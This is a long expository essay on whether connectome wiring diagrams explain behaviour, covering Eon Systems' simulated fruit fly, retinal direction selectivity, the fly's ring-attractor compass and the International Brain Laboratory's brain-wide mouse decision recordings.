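In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walked to some food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. According to Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote of "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, reported that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

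Eon Systems soon gave a much more cautious account of how the fly works. The brain is Shiu's simulation, and Philip Shiu is now the company's head of engineering. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints that moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes information between the two. When the body touches virtual sugar or collects virtual dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. It then reads the activity of a few of the neurons that, in a real fly, send commands to the body. Two of them steer, one sets the walking speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.

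These neurons affect the legs only by adjusting separate controllers, which Eon had trained to imitate how real flies walk. The company compares this to driving a car with a steering wheel and an accelerator. The engineers set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the controllers. The simulated brain also receives signals from Lappalainen's model of the visual system, but Eon calls these "decorative" because they barely influence what the fly does.

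Shiu's team had already tested the grooming and feeding circuits against real flies, so the connectome may well have helped determine when the fly groomed or ate. But the realistic walking came from the trained controllers. Eon acknowledges that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a preprint about what they called a "digital sphinx". They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body. Then they used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, but *C. elegans* has no legs, so its wiring can hardly contain instructions for walking. The trained network must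 have supplied the skill.

Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory explained in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that even a network as small as the worm's, with about 300 neurons, contains enough information for a learning program to turn into plausible leg movements. He said the preprint pointed to an important control, testing whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. Srinivas Turaga, a senior member of Lappalainen's team, said that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might generate a walking fly. His objection applies whether Eon also used reinforcement learning, as the article reports, or used only imitation, the one method Eon's own account mentions. Shiu partly agreed with the critics, and said he would rather call the simulation a digital twin or an embodied model than a full copy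 of a fly. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and takes the idea of uploading seriously, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

The male connectome led to a second round of demonstrations in September. The software engineer Alex Wormuth began livestreaming an attempt to train a simulated fly brain to play the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulates sensory neurons, and his software converts the brain's activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the software stimulates two dopamine neurons as reinforcement, according to Gizmodo (2026). Leong (2026) reported in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that another developer, Jessica Paquette, set up a similar project with Super Mario 64 and that a third project uses the rhythm game Beat Saber. TechSpot (2026) said it was not yet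 clear whether either the Doom or the Mario project would produce a capable player.

Even if the network played well, that would show little about the connectome. A fly has no neuron for pressing a button, so the developer has to decide which neural activity counts as a press, and a clever choice can account for much of the performance. If training changes the connection strengths, the network is also no longer the one that scientists mapped.

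To find out whether the wiring mattered, the developers would need to rerun the system with a scrambled connectome and the same inputs, controllers and amount of training. If the scrambled version did as well, the real wiring contributed nothing to the result. They could also remove the brain and feed the sensory signals directly to the trained part. These comparisons are not new or difficult. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, an early attempt at a whole-brain fly model, included a shuffled network.

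The method of scrambling the wiring also matters. Shiu's shuffle preserved the overall mix of strong and weak connections, but individual neurons could end up with much stronger or weaker inputs than before. The shuffled brains may therefore have failed partly because of those changes, rather than because neurons lost their particular partners. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) separates these two effects in the fly larva. Its main finding is that the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determine the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring determines where particular inputs go. A fair test of a simulated fly should therefore preserve the number and strength of each neuron's connections and randomise only which neurons they join.

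Even if a version of the Doom player outperformed a copy with scrambled wiring, it would still need to behave like a fly. Researchers could test this by silencing a neuron in the simulation to predict how the behaviour will change, then silencing the same neuron in a living fly. Shiu's feeding model has passed many tests of this kind. The Doom player can't be tested this way because there is no living fly playing Doom to compare it with.

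## Wiring diagrams made to answer a question: retina and insect navigation

Shiu's fly simulation did best on feeding and grooming, where biologists already knew what the circuits were for. For two other circuits, neuroscientists had also proposed specific mechanisms before they examined the wiring, and they knew roughly which connections each mechanism would need. One of these circuits, in the mammalian retina, detects the direction of motion. The other, in the insect brain, works as a compass.

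### Cells that respond to motion in one direction

The retina is the sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which excite ganglion cells, whose axons run to the brain. In 1964 Horace Barlow and colleagues described ganglion cells in rabbits that respond strongly to motion in one direction (the preferred direction) and barely respond to motion the opposite way (the null direction). The light-sensitive cells show no such preference, so it has to arise somewhere in between.

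Much of the evidence pointed to starburst amacrine cells, whose dendrites spread out evenly from the cell body. These cells have no axon and send signals from the outer parts of their dendrites, releasing both GABA, which inhibits ganglion cells, and acetylcholine, which excites them. Greene and colleagues (2016), in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs*, recount earlier experiments in which destroying or inactivating starburst cells weakened the ganglion cells' directional responses. Other experiments had found that each starburst dendrite responds most to motion from the cell body toward the dendrite's tip.

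Recordings from pairs of cells had also shown that a starburst cell inhibits a ganglion cell more strongly if it sits on the null side, the side from which null motion arrives. The reason was unclear. Starburst cells on the null side might make more synapses, or the same number of stronger ones. The connections might depend on where the two cell bodies sit, or on which way each dendrite points. Some theorists also thought that starburst cells add excitation during preferred motion, which would require many synapses from dendrites pointing in the preferred direction. Researchers using light microscopes had got contradictory results, because the dendrites of the two kinds of cell run so close together that near misses look like contacts.

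### Recording the cells, then tracing their inputs

Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011) used an electron microscope to look for the answer in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*. They first filled the ganglion cells of a mouse retina with a calcium-sensitive dye and projected bars moving in eight directions onto the retina. Of the 634 cells they filmed, 25 were directional cells of the type they wanted, and the cells' preferred directions fell into four groups at right angles. They needed these recordings because the direction such a cell prefers can't be determined from its shape.

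They then preserved the tissue and imaged a block of 350 by 300 by 60 micrometres, shaving off 23 nanometres at a time. They used blood vessels as landmarks to find the recorded cells again, and traced the dendrites of six. They then chose 24 swellings on other cells that each wrapped around one of these dendrites, followed each swelling back to its cell body, and found that all 24 belonged to starburst cells.

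The team next checked 9,260 places where a traced starburst dendrite passed within 1.5 micrometres of a traced ganglion cell. The stain had left the inside of the cells blank to make tracing easier, so the team could not see the internal structures of a synapse. It counted 831 of the places as synapses because they had the same wrapped shape. In another 2,650, the cells only touched. The team also examined 43 wrapped contacts in a second retina with an ordinary stain, and all of them had the internal structures of a synapse.

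Ganglion cells received 524 synapses from starburst cells that sat within 45 degrees of the null direction, but only 41 from those within 45 degrees of the preferred direction. On average, the starburst dendrites pointed 165 degrees away from the ganglion cell's preferred direction.

A ganglion cell that prefers rightward motion, for example, gets most of its inhibition from starburst dendrites that point left. These dendrites release GABA when an object moves outward along them, so leftward motion silences the ganglion cell. They release little when an object moves right, because it is then moving inward along them, so the ganglion cell can fire.

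Briggman and colleagues could also separate the position of a cell from the direction of its dendrites. Where a starburst cell sat off to one side, the dendrites that made synapses ran about 24 degrees closer to the null direction than the line between the two cell bodies did. The full set of contacts, including touches without synapses, showed no such bias. Different branches of one starburst cell therefore synapse with different partners, so a rule like "cell A connects to cell B" can't describe the wiring. Paired recordings would not have shown this, since they measure only the total effect of one cell on another.

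The result ruled out symmetrical wiring in which only synapse strengths differ, though the null-side synapses might still be stronger as well as more numerous. It also counted against the extra-excitation theory, because so few synapses came from dendrites pointing the preferred way. The team had traced only six ganglion cells and an estimated 11 percent of the starburst cells in the block, but they didn't need a complete connectome because the explanations made such different predictions. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a recent review of amacrine cells, still gives this wiring as part of the standard explanation.

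### Where the starburst cells get their preference

The 2011 study assumed that starburst dendrites respond more strongly to outward motion than to inward motion. One explanation was that signals from inputs near the cell body take longer to reach the tip of the dendrite, so signals from along the dendrite would arrive at the tip together during outward motion. But in its simplest form, this explanation implies that the cell body should respond more strongly to inward motion, and recordings show that it also responds more strongly to outward motion.

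Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* that the delay comes from different types of bipolar cell, before signals reach the starburst cell. Suppose slow bipolar cells connect near the starburst cell's body, fast ones connect 40 micrometres further out, and the slow ones lag by 80 milliseconds. An object moving outward at half a millimetre per second takes 80 milliseconds to travel from the slow cells to the fast ones, so both signals arrive together and add up. An object moving inward reaches the slow cells 80 milliseconds after the fast ones, and the slow signal lags by another 80, so the two signals arrive 160 milliseconds apart.

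The team tested this on the images from the 2011 study. Paid workers traced some neurons, and volunteers traced others through EyeWire, an online game in which players colour in a neuron slice by slice. Typically five to ten people coloured each small cube of tissue, and the software combined their answers by vote. Together, the workers and volunteers reconstructed 195 bipolar axons and 79 starburst cells from the "Off" pathway, the part of the circuit that responds to dimming. A bipolar type called BC2 mostly touched starburst dendrites near the cell body, and another called BC3a touched them further out. Earlier recordings had shown BC2 lagging BC3a by 50 to 100 milliseconds, as the theory required.

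However, the 2011 stain hid the synapses, so Kim and colleagues had measured how much surface the cells shared. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2016; a different Ding from the one in the MICrONS study) imaged a new piece of retina in which synapses were visible. In *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*, they reported that BC2 connected along much of the same stretch as BC3a, which would weaken the proposed effect. A third type, BC1, connected closer to the cell body. The "On" pathway, which responds to brightening, also had different bipolar types near the cell body and further out, but an earlier study suggested that the type near the cell body had the wrong timing.

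Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites*, measured the timing directly in the On pathway. They gave starburst cells a protein that glows in the presence of glutamate, the chemical that bipolar cells release. Inputs near the cell body kept releasing glutamate while a light stayed on, and inputs further out mostly released it at the start. Both began at about the same time, without a delay like the one in the example above, so the useful difference was in how long the signals lasted. In the team's model, swapping the two kinds of input reversed the dendrite's preference. But the timing mattered mainly for objects slower than half a millimetre per second, and real starburst cells can detect the direction of objects moving four times as fast, so they must have other mechanisms too.

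Inhibition between starburst cells is probably one of them. In rabbits, starburst cells inhibit one another far out along the dendrites. Ding and colleagues found that in mice they do so only on the third of each dendrite nearest the cell body. When the team modelled both arrangements, the mouse version could detect slower movement across the retina. This suits the mouse's smaller eye, where an object crossing the view at 10 degrees per second moves across the retina at only 300 micrometres per second, compared with 1,500 in a rabbit. The model predicted that mouse starburst cells would still detect direction at 100 micrometres per second, and calcium imaging confirmed it. The model also predicted that blocking inhibition would impair direction detection most when the moving object stood out strongly from its background, and a drug that blocks GABA receptors had that effect.

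Genetic experiments showed that the importance of each mechanism depends on the conditions. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*, removed inhibition onto starburst cells. Direction selectivity in the On pathway depended on this inhibition against a noisy background but not against a plain one. Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, made the starburst dendrites respond equally to motion in both directions. The ganglion cells remained direction-selective, apparently because excitation and inhibition from the starburst cells still reached them at different times. This is compatible with the wiring found in 2011, but it means that the dendrites' preference for outward motion is only one way the retina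 uses that wiring.

Researchers are still working out how much excitation and inhibition each contribute. Huang, Taylor and Protti (2026), in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, study this with dynamic clamp, in which a computer injects a living cell with the current that a chosen set of synapses would produce. This lets them vary excitation and inhibition separately, which nobody can do by editing a wiring diagram.

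### A compass that theorists described first

In the 1980s and 1990s, biologists studied neurons in rats that fire when the animal faces a particular direction, wherever it is in the room. The neurons keep working for a while in the dark, so the brain must be able to store a heading and update it as the animal turns. William Skaggs and colleagues in 1995, and Kechen Zhang in 1996, described networks, now called ring attractors, that could do this.

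We can picture the neurons in a circle, with each one standing for a heading. Each neuron excites its neighbours and, through inhibitory cells, suppresses neurons further away. A cluster of active neurons therefore keeps itself active and silences other clusters, so the ring settles on a single bump of activity. The bump can rest at any point on the circle, and its position represents the heading. The theorists added two more sets of neurons to move the bump. Both connect back to the ring with a shift, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the animal turns, one set becomes more active than the other and pushes the bump round the ring.

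Some heading neurons in insects lie in a ring, unlike those in rats, for which the circle was only a convenient way to draw the network. The central complex, in the middle of the insect brain, has four connected regions, most of which are divided into repeating columns. According to *The diversity of lepidopteran spatial orientation strategies*, a review of navigation in butterflies and moths, its neurons fall into two main groups, those that bring in signals from elsewhere and those that link the columns. In the fruit fly, one of the four regions, the ellipsoid body, is ring-shaped.

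In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman filmed the activity of neurons in this ring while flies, their heads held still, walked on a ball in a virtual scene. They saw a single bump of activity that moved around the ring as the fly turned. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, with growing errors, and it persisted when the fly stood still. The bump's position keeps a consistent relation to the surroundings for a while, but that relation can differ from fly to fly, so no position on the ring always corresponds to north.

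A bump that tracks heading could also come from a simpler circuit that copies its sensory input. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested this by using light to activate neurons at another point on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. When they switched the light off, the artificial bump persisted and moved naturally. This is what a ring attractor should do, and the team concluded that local excitation and widespread inhibition were responsible. In the same year, Jonathan Green and colleagues identified neurons that shift the bump clockwise or anticlockwise. Stimulating these neurons moved the bump in the predicted direction, and disabling them made the compass unreliable in the dark.

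In 2021 Brad Hulse and colleagues published a connectome of the whole central complex. It contained the main parts of the theorists' design, including the loops that sustain the bump and the shifted connections that turn it. The match was impressive because the theory had been developed for rats a quarter of a century earlier. The wiring alone wouldn't have proved that the circuit works this way, because, as with the worm, the same connections can produce different activity. But researchers already knew about the bump and the responses to stimulation.

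Other interventions clarified what flies use the compass for. *Innate visual attraction before, during and after escape from adverse substrates*, a study of carpenter ants, summarises the results in flies. When researchers disrupted the heading system, flies could no longer hold a course at a chosen angle to a bright stripe, but they could still head towards one, which doesn't require a stored heading.

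### Adding vectors with waves of activity

A fly doesn't always travel in the direction it faces, since it can drift or step sideways. To know where it is going, it has to combine its heading with its movement relative to its body. This involves adding vectors, which are quantities with both a length and a direction.

A ring of neurons can represent a vector as a wave. If the vector has length A and points at angle φ, the neuron at angle θ on the ring has activity

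r(θ) = A cos(θ − φ)

The wave peaks at the neuron whose angle matches the vector's direction, and its height gives the length. (Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so in practice the wave rises and falls around a baseline.) Two such waves always add up to a third wave of the same shape, and the third wave represents the sum of the two vectors. For example, take a vector of length 3 at 0° and one of length 4 at 90°:

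| Neuron's angle | First wave | Second wave | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 53° | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 90° | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 180° | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The sum peaks at 5, at about 53°. Drawing the two vectors end to end gives the same answer, because they form the short sides of a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Each neuron only has to add its two inputs, without doing any trigonometry.

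In 2022 Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon, and separately Jenny Lu and colleagues, reported that the fly's central complex works this way. *Building an Egocentric-to-Allocentric Travelling Direction Transformation Model for Enhanced Navigation* summarises the first study as showing that the circuits map two-dimensional vectors onto sinusoidal patterns of activity. Four sets of neurons each carry a copy of the heading wave. The height of each copy depends on how fast the fly is moving along one of four diagonals: forward-left, forward-right, back-left or back-right. The wiring shifts each copy by the matching angle, and another group of neurons adds the shifted copies together.

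Suppose the forward-left wave has height 3, the forward-right wave has height 4, and the other two are silent. The diagonals are at right angles, so the sum is again 5, at 53° from the forward-left diagonal. That diagonal is 45° to the left of the fly's heading, so the fly is travelling about 8° to the right of where it faces. Recordings show the waves, but researchers needed the wiring to see which columns each set of neurons connects to, and therefore how far it shifts the wave. When Lu's team disrupted one of the forward-signalling neuron types, walking flies became worse at tracking their position from their own movements.

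An animal can track its distance and direction from its starting point by continually adding up its velocity. *Spatiotemporal computations in the insect celestial compass* models this process by replacing each wave with a complex number, multiplying heading by speed to get velocity, and using the result to update a memory. Researchers have found neurons in flies that seem to represent the direction the animal wants to go. According to *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, these neurons adjust the balance between pairs of steering neurons, which turn the fly left or right.

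### Why the wiring was informative

Researchers knew that a ganglion cell signals rightward motion, and that the ring tracks heading, before they mapped either circuit. They could therefore ask whether the connections were suited to those computations. The Human Brain Project had no such description of what its block of cortex computes, and the mouse in the MICrONS experiment was not performing a task.

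They also had rival mechanisms that required different wiring. Even so, if Briggman's team had found equal numbers of synapses on both sides, unequal synapse strength would have remained a possible explanation that the images could not confirm.

Researchers needed recordings to interpret the wiring diagrams. In the second retina, which nobody had recorded from, the team saw that the starburst dendrites contacting a ganglion cell mostly pointed one way, but they could not tell whether that was the cell's null direction. In the fly, the recordings and the connectome came from different animals, but researchers could still combine them by matching neurons by type, because the same types recur in every fly.

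Finally, they could intervene. Without the artificial bump, they couldn't have ruled out a circuit that merely copied its input, and without Hanson's experiment, they might easily have assumed that ganglion cells depend entirely on the preference of starburst dendrites. Two successes can't show that these conditions guarantee an answer. The 2014 timing theory addressed a clear function and made a specific prediction about wiring, but measuring the inputs along starburst dendrites still took another eight years.

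### What comprehensive maps added

Supporters of collecting data first can fairly reply that broad datasets also helped answer these questions, often with little extra work. Briggman's team imaged everything in its block and traced only what it needed, so others could use the same images to study bipolar cells. *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics* describes researchers also reusing the later retina images to answer further questions. In the fly, one connectome covered every neuron in the central complex, so groups working on heading, travel and steering could all consult it without slicing another brain.

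Such maps also reveal things nobody was looking for. While extending the timing theory to the On pathway, Greene and colleagues identified a new type of bipolar cell. Hulse's team found new types of neuron in the central complex and previously unknown routes in and out of it. A reconstruction limited to the parts of the ring attractor would have missed most of these. Similarly, Jain and Lichtman note that Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the pioneer of brain anatomy, drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he was illustrating. A connectome includes the other connections too, though Jain and Lichtman admit that this makes any particular pathway harder to pick out.

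These are good reasons to save and share complete images, but no dataset is equally useful for every question. The stain used on the retina in 2011 hid the synapses, so Ding's team had to image new tissue to check the timing theory. The extra cost is also low only if someone else has already paid for the map, and much of a map's cost comes from tracing and proofreading parts that may never help answer a question.

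Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that, for senses other than vision, fly connectomes have more often completed and confirmed existing circuit models than produced wholly unexpected ones. For example, the wiring for head grooming largely refined a layout that biologists already expected. For smell, temperature and humidity, the maps revealed more neuron types and more ways for them to interact than earlier studies had found. These results support making comprehensive maps, but mostly as a source of parts and connections that researchers then have to test.

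Even a complete list of synapses can leave out how signals travel. In the retina, starburst cells on every side excite a ganglion cell with acetylcholine, although about 90 percent of the large wrapped synapses come from the null side. *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system* addresses this puzzle by combining electron-microscope images with recordings and a sensor for acetylcholine. Acetylcholine from one release site appears to reach several nearby neurons, so it can act on cells that the wrapped synapses don't connect. *iGABASnFR2 is an improved genetically encoded protein sensor of GABA* describes a glowing protein that detects direction-selective GABA signals in the retina, so researchers can now directly measure the inhibition they expected from the 2011 wiring diagram.

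## The International Brain Laboratory: recording one decision across the whole mouse brain

When biologists studied the fly's compass, they already knew which part of the brain to examine. Decisions are harder to locate because they involve seeing, remembering, choosing and moving. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) is a consortium launched in 2017 with funding from Wellcome and the Simons Foundation. Its members recorded from nearly every region of the mouse brain while mice made the same simple decision, and published the results in *Nature* in September 2025.

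### One task for twelve laboratories

A mouse brain has more than 300 identified regions. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) explains that neuroscientists had recorded only a minority of them under comparable conditions. Laboratories usually chose a region because earlier work pointed to it, then used their own task and analysis. If two laboratories' results disagreed, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the brain regions, the tasks or the analyses.

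*Distributed coding of choice, action and engagement across the mouse brain* (Steinmetz, Zatka-Haas and colleagues, 2019) reported recordings from about 30,000 neurons in 42 regions, in which signals about an upcoming choice were rare and confined to certain regions. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) used a different visual task and reported neurons that accumulated evidence for a choice in most areas. The IBL's founders wanted to avoid this kind of confusion. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) described their plan for a standard task, coordinated recordings across the brain, and theoretical work to interpret them.

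In the task, a mouse sits in front of a screen with its head held still and its front paws on a small Lego wheel. Once it has kept the wheel still for about half a second, a striped patch appears on the left or right. Turning the wheel slides the patch across the screen. If the mouse brings the patch to the centre, it gets a drop of water. If it moves the patch too far the wrong way, it hears a burst of noise and has to wait longer for the next trial.

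The patch's contrast varies from strong to invisible. On invisible trials the mouse has to guess, but it can improve its odds by learning which side is more likely. For the first 90 trials, the patch is equally likely to appear on either side. It then appears on one side 80 percent of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, after which the more likely side switches without warning. Trained mice chose correctly on 81 percent of all trials and 59 percent of the invisible ones.

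The laboratories used the same mouse strain, equipment and automated training programme. They inserted Neuropixels probes on a grid that covered one side of the brain, so they didn't have to decide beforehand which regions mattered. Afterwards they sent the brains to London, where technicians imaged them to find where each probe had been. Twelve laboratories made 699 probe insertions in 139 mice and reached 279 brain areas. They used at most two probes at a time, so the map combines 459 sessions and doesn't show the whole brain during any one decision.

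### 621,733 units but 75,708 neurons

The paper's abstract gives a total of 621,733 recorded neurons, while an IBL member said in the press release that there were over 650,000. The analyses used only the 75,708 neurons that passed the strictest quality test, about 12 percent of the total.

The difference comes from spike sorting, the step that assigns spikes to cells. Software groups spikes of similar shape into units, but a unit may mix spikes from several neighbouring cells. Meshulam and colleagues kept a unit only if its spikes were large enough, few seemed to have fallen below the detection threshold, and they almost never came too close together. The last check works because a neuron needs a millisecond or two to recover after each spike, so two spikes closer than that probably came from different cells.

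Most of the rejected units probably contain real spikes, but nobody can be confident that each one represents a single neuron. The test also removed more units in some regions than in others. To compare regions fairly, the team limited its main analyses to the 201 regions with at least 20 good neurons from two or more sessions, which left 62,857 neurons.

### How to avoid decoding slow drift

Probes can shift slightly in the tissue during a session, which makes a neuron's firing rate appear to rise or fall. If the apparent rate falls over an hour, and the patch happens to favour the right side more often towards the end, software could "decode" the favoured side from the neuron even if the neuron had nothing to do with it. Testing on held-out trials from the same session wouldn't reveal the error, because those trials would contain the same drift.

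The companion paper on expectation, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025), used "pseudosessions" to check for this. For each real session, the team generated 1,000 alternative sequences of left and right patches by the same rules. The mouse had never seen these sequences, so any success in decoding them from its brain activity had to come from drift or chance. The team counted a real session's score as significant only if it beat 95 percent of the pseudosession scores, and subtracted the typical pseudosession score from it. In one recording from the orbitofrontal cortex, the subtraction lowered the R² from 0.35 to 0.28.

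Meshulam's team used the same method for the side of the patch. Choices and rewards depend on what the mouse does, so the team generated fake sessions for those variables with a model of how mice choose. The team had no good model of how a mouse turns a wheel, so it used wheel movements from other sessions.

### What the recordings contained

The table shows how widely the researchers could decode each variable. The last row comes from Findling and colleagues, who used slightly different rules for including regions.

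| Variable | Time window | Regions with significant decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 0.1 seconds after it appeared | 40 of 201 |
| Choice of left or right | Last 0.1 seconds before the wheel moved | More than for the patch |
| Reward or error | First 0.2 seconds after feedback | Nearly all |
| Wheel speed | From 0.2 seconds before movement to 1 second after | 163 of 201 |
| Expected side | From 0.6 to 0.1 seconds before the patch appeared | 73 of 242 |

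Signals about the patch reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42. They appeared after 100 to 120 milliseconds in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where they built up gradually instead of peaking briefly. But mice usually choose the side where the patch is, so a decoder trained to detect the patch's side may be detecting the choice instead. To separate the two, Meshulam and colleagues also compared trials that had the same choice and block but the patch on different sides. By this test, only 0.5 percent of neurons responded to the side of the patch, and 19 regions had significantly more such neurons than expected by chance.

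In the same kind of matched comparison, 4 percent of neurons signalled the mouse's upcoming choice. The signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker in many areas of cortex. This was one of the more useful findings because earlier research on decisions had concentrated on the cortex and a few regions connected to it.

**Reward and movement.** The researchers could tell from activity in nearly any region whether the mouse had just been right or wrong. Alexandre Pouget, a co-founder of the IBL, said that reward in particular "lit up the brain like a Christmas tree". But mice lick when they get their water reward, and activity in many regions then rose and fell about ten times a second, in step with the licking. The team concluded that movement probably mattered more than reward itself.

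Findling and colleagues could decode which side the mouse should expect in 73 of 242 regions (30 percent). They had not corrected this figure for the number of regions tested, and about 12 regions would pass their threshold by chance. After they added calcium imaging of the cortex and made the correction, 58 regions (24 percent) remained. These included the visual thalamus and primary visual cortex, where some theories would not predict signs of expectation before the patch appears.

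The researchers also worked out how the mice formed their expectations. An ideal observer would use the positions of earlier patches, but most mice seemed to average their own recent choices:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (1 if the mouse chose right, 0 if it chose left)

The estimate is the probability the mouse assigns to the patch appearing on the right, and α sets how quickly older choices lose influence. If α is 0.18, a mouse with an estimate of 0.5 will raise it to 0.59 after one choice to the right and to about 0.66 after a second. Typically, a choice lost most of its influence over five or six trials, which is close to the best rate for a mouse using this rule. The rule fitted the mice's behaviour better than the ideal observer did, and brain activity also tracked it more closely. This rule is the closest either paper comes to an explanation, because it describes how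 the mouse calculates something rather than just where a signal appears.

### What varied between laboratories

The consortium also checked whether its laboratories got the same results. In an early study of behaviour alone, mice learned the task at different speeds in different laboratories but performed similarly once trained. For the recordings, every laboratory aimed a probe along the same path through visual cortex, the hippocampus and the thalamus.

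Some results differed between laboratories even with shared equipment and procedures. Probes sometimes missed their targets, so laboratories that meant to record the same cells sometimes recorded neighbouring ones. Tests of whether single neurons responded to the task were also unreliable, because each laboratory had too few recordings to detect small effects consistently. Results agreed better after the consortium excluded recordings that failed shared quality checks. Laboratories that share neither equipment nor quality checks probably differ more, which strengthens the case for a common task.

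### Are decisions really distributed?

In *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory announced that the map "challenges the traditional hierarchical view" and shows that decision-making is distributed across many regions. But the result has at least two possible explanations. Many regions might make the decision together, or a few might make it and send the result to the rest, which need it to prepare the body or learn from the outcome. In either case, researchers could decode the choice from activity in many regions.

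An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by silencing regions, but neither paper reports doing so. Meshulam and colleagues cite earlier studies in which animals kept deciding almost normally after researchers silenced regions with clear decision signals. They say that their data can't show whether each region makes its own contribution to the decision. Yet they also claim to have ruled out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces the behaviour, which goes too far because a region can carry a copy of a decision without helping to make it.

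Movement causes a second difficulty. The team measured choice signals before the wheel moved, so the signals can't be a reaction to the turning wheel or the moving patch. But a mouse may tense a muscle or shift its weight before the wheel turns, and the team acknowledges that the signals may reflect preparation for movement or copies of commands to the muscles.

Findling and colleagues tested a similar objection to their result, that mice might lean or look towards the expected side. Using video of the mice, they could predict the expected side from posture and movement in 65 of 171 sessions. They then subtracted that prediction and used brain activity to decode what was left. Decoding still worked well in the regions where it had worked well before, and a separate check on eye position gave a similar result. So the movements they tracked can't fully account for the signal, although video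 doesn't capture all muscle tension.

Findling and colleagues considered whether "motor preparation" would be a better name for the signal they found in motor regions. They argued that the name matters less than the signal's properties: it predicts the mouse's guesses and depends on its last five or six choices. But a mouse that was only getting ready to repeat its recent choices would have a signal with the same properties. The difference between expectation and motor preparation matters because they take the result as support for the theory that the brain combines expectations with evidence at every level, from the senses to the muscles. They also found that signals in some regions helped predict later signals in others, often in both directions. A third region that drives both could produce the same pattern, as with the pairs of neurons in the early plans for the BRAIN Initiative.

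According to the IBL's announcement, activity related to the task made up about 5 percent of the variability in the recordings, and ongoing activity accounted for the rest. A small signal can still guide behaviour, but the number of regions with a detectable signal is little guide to how much each one contributes. That number also depends partly on how much data each region has. Findling and colleagues estimated that they needed about ten recordings per region to reach the significance they reported, but half the regions had six or fewer, so they may have missed some regions.

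Finally, every mouse had trained extensively on one task, so the IBL's map may not apply to decisions in general. Khilkevich's results suggest that widespread decision signals also occur in at least one other visual task. But in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (2024), Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues trained mice to judge sounds and found more specialised regions. They could decode the sound from the auditory cortex and the choice from the secondary motor cortex, which suggested to them that the brain computes each locally. They recorded only in the cortex, so their results don't directly contradict the IBL's.

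### Was it worth recording everything?

*Nature*'s *Peer Review File* shows that the referees of an earlier version disagreed about this. One praised the dataset but wrote that readers would learn "essentially nothing new about how the brain works". This referee thought the companion paper had done better, but wondered whether a much smaller study could have found the same thing. Another replied, in effect, that only a survey of the whole brain could have revealed the strong choice signals in the midbrain and hindbrain, where few people had been looking.

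The survey corrected a bias in which brain regions neuroscientists study, which focused studies would have been slow to do. But it did not explain how a mouse decides. The sceptical referee was right that the first paper started without precise hypotheses, but also expected the data to yield real discoveries with more work. The published version added some of what the referees had wanted, including an analysis of how activity in different regions is related.

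Other scientists valued the data more than the first conclusions. Floris de Lange, a neuroscientist outside the project, said in The Transmitter's *Everything everywhere all at once* that the public dataset lets researchers test new ideas easily. Juan Lerma, who also commented on MICrONS, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *First "Complete" Map of Brain Activity in Mice Revealed* (2025) that the results mostly confirmed what smaller studies had hinted at. Rafael Yuste pointed out in the same article that optical methods had already recorded more than a million neurons in one mouse. However, the IBL needed the more precise timing of electrodes to see which regions responded first.

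Researchers have begun to reuse the recordings. In *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, modellers take data from 20 of the mice, hide one recorded region in each, and try to predict its activity from the others. If this works well, it could partly make up for no mouse having probes everywhere. Better probes would also help. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, who are not part of the IBL study, described recordings from two new probes with 3,072 channels in total in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (July 2026). They decoded the movements of licking mice from more than 20 regions. The IBL has renewed funding and plans to study questions other than decision-making, with outside scientists proposing some of the projects.

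### Information that a language model doesn't use

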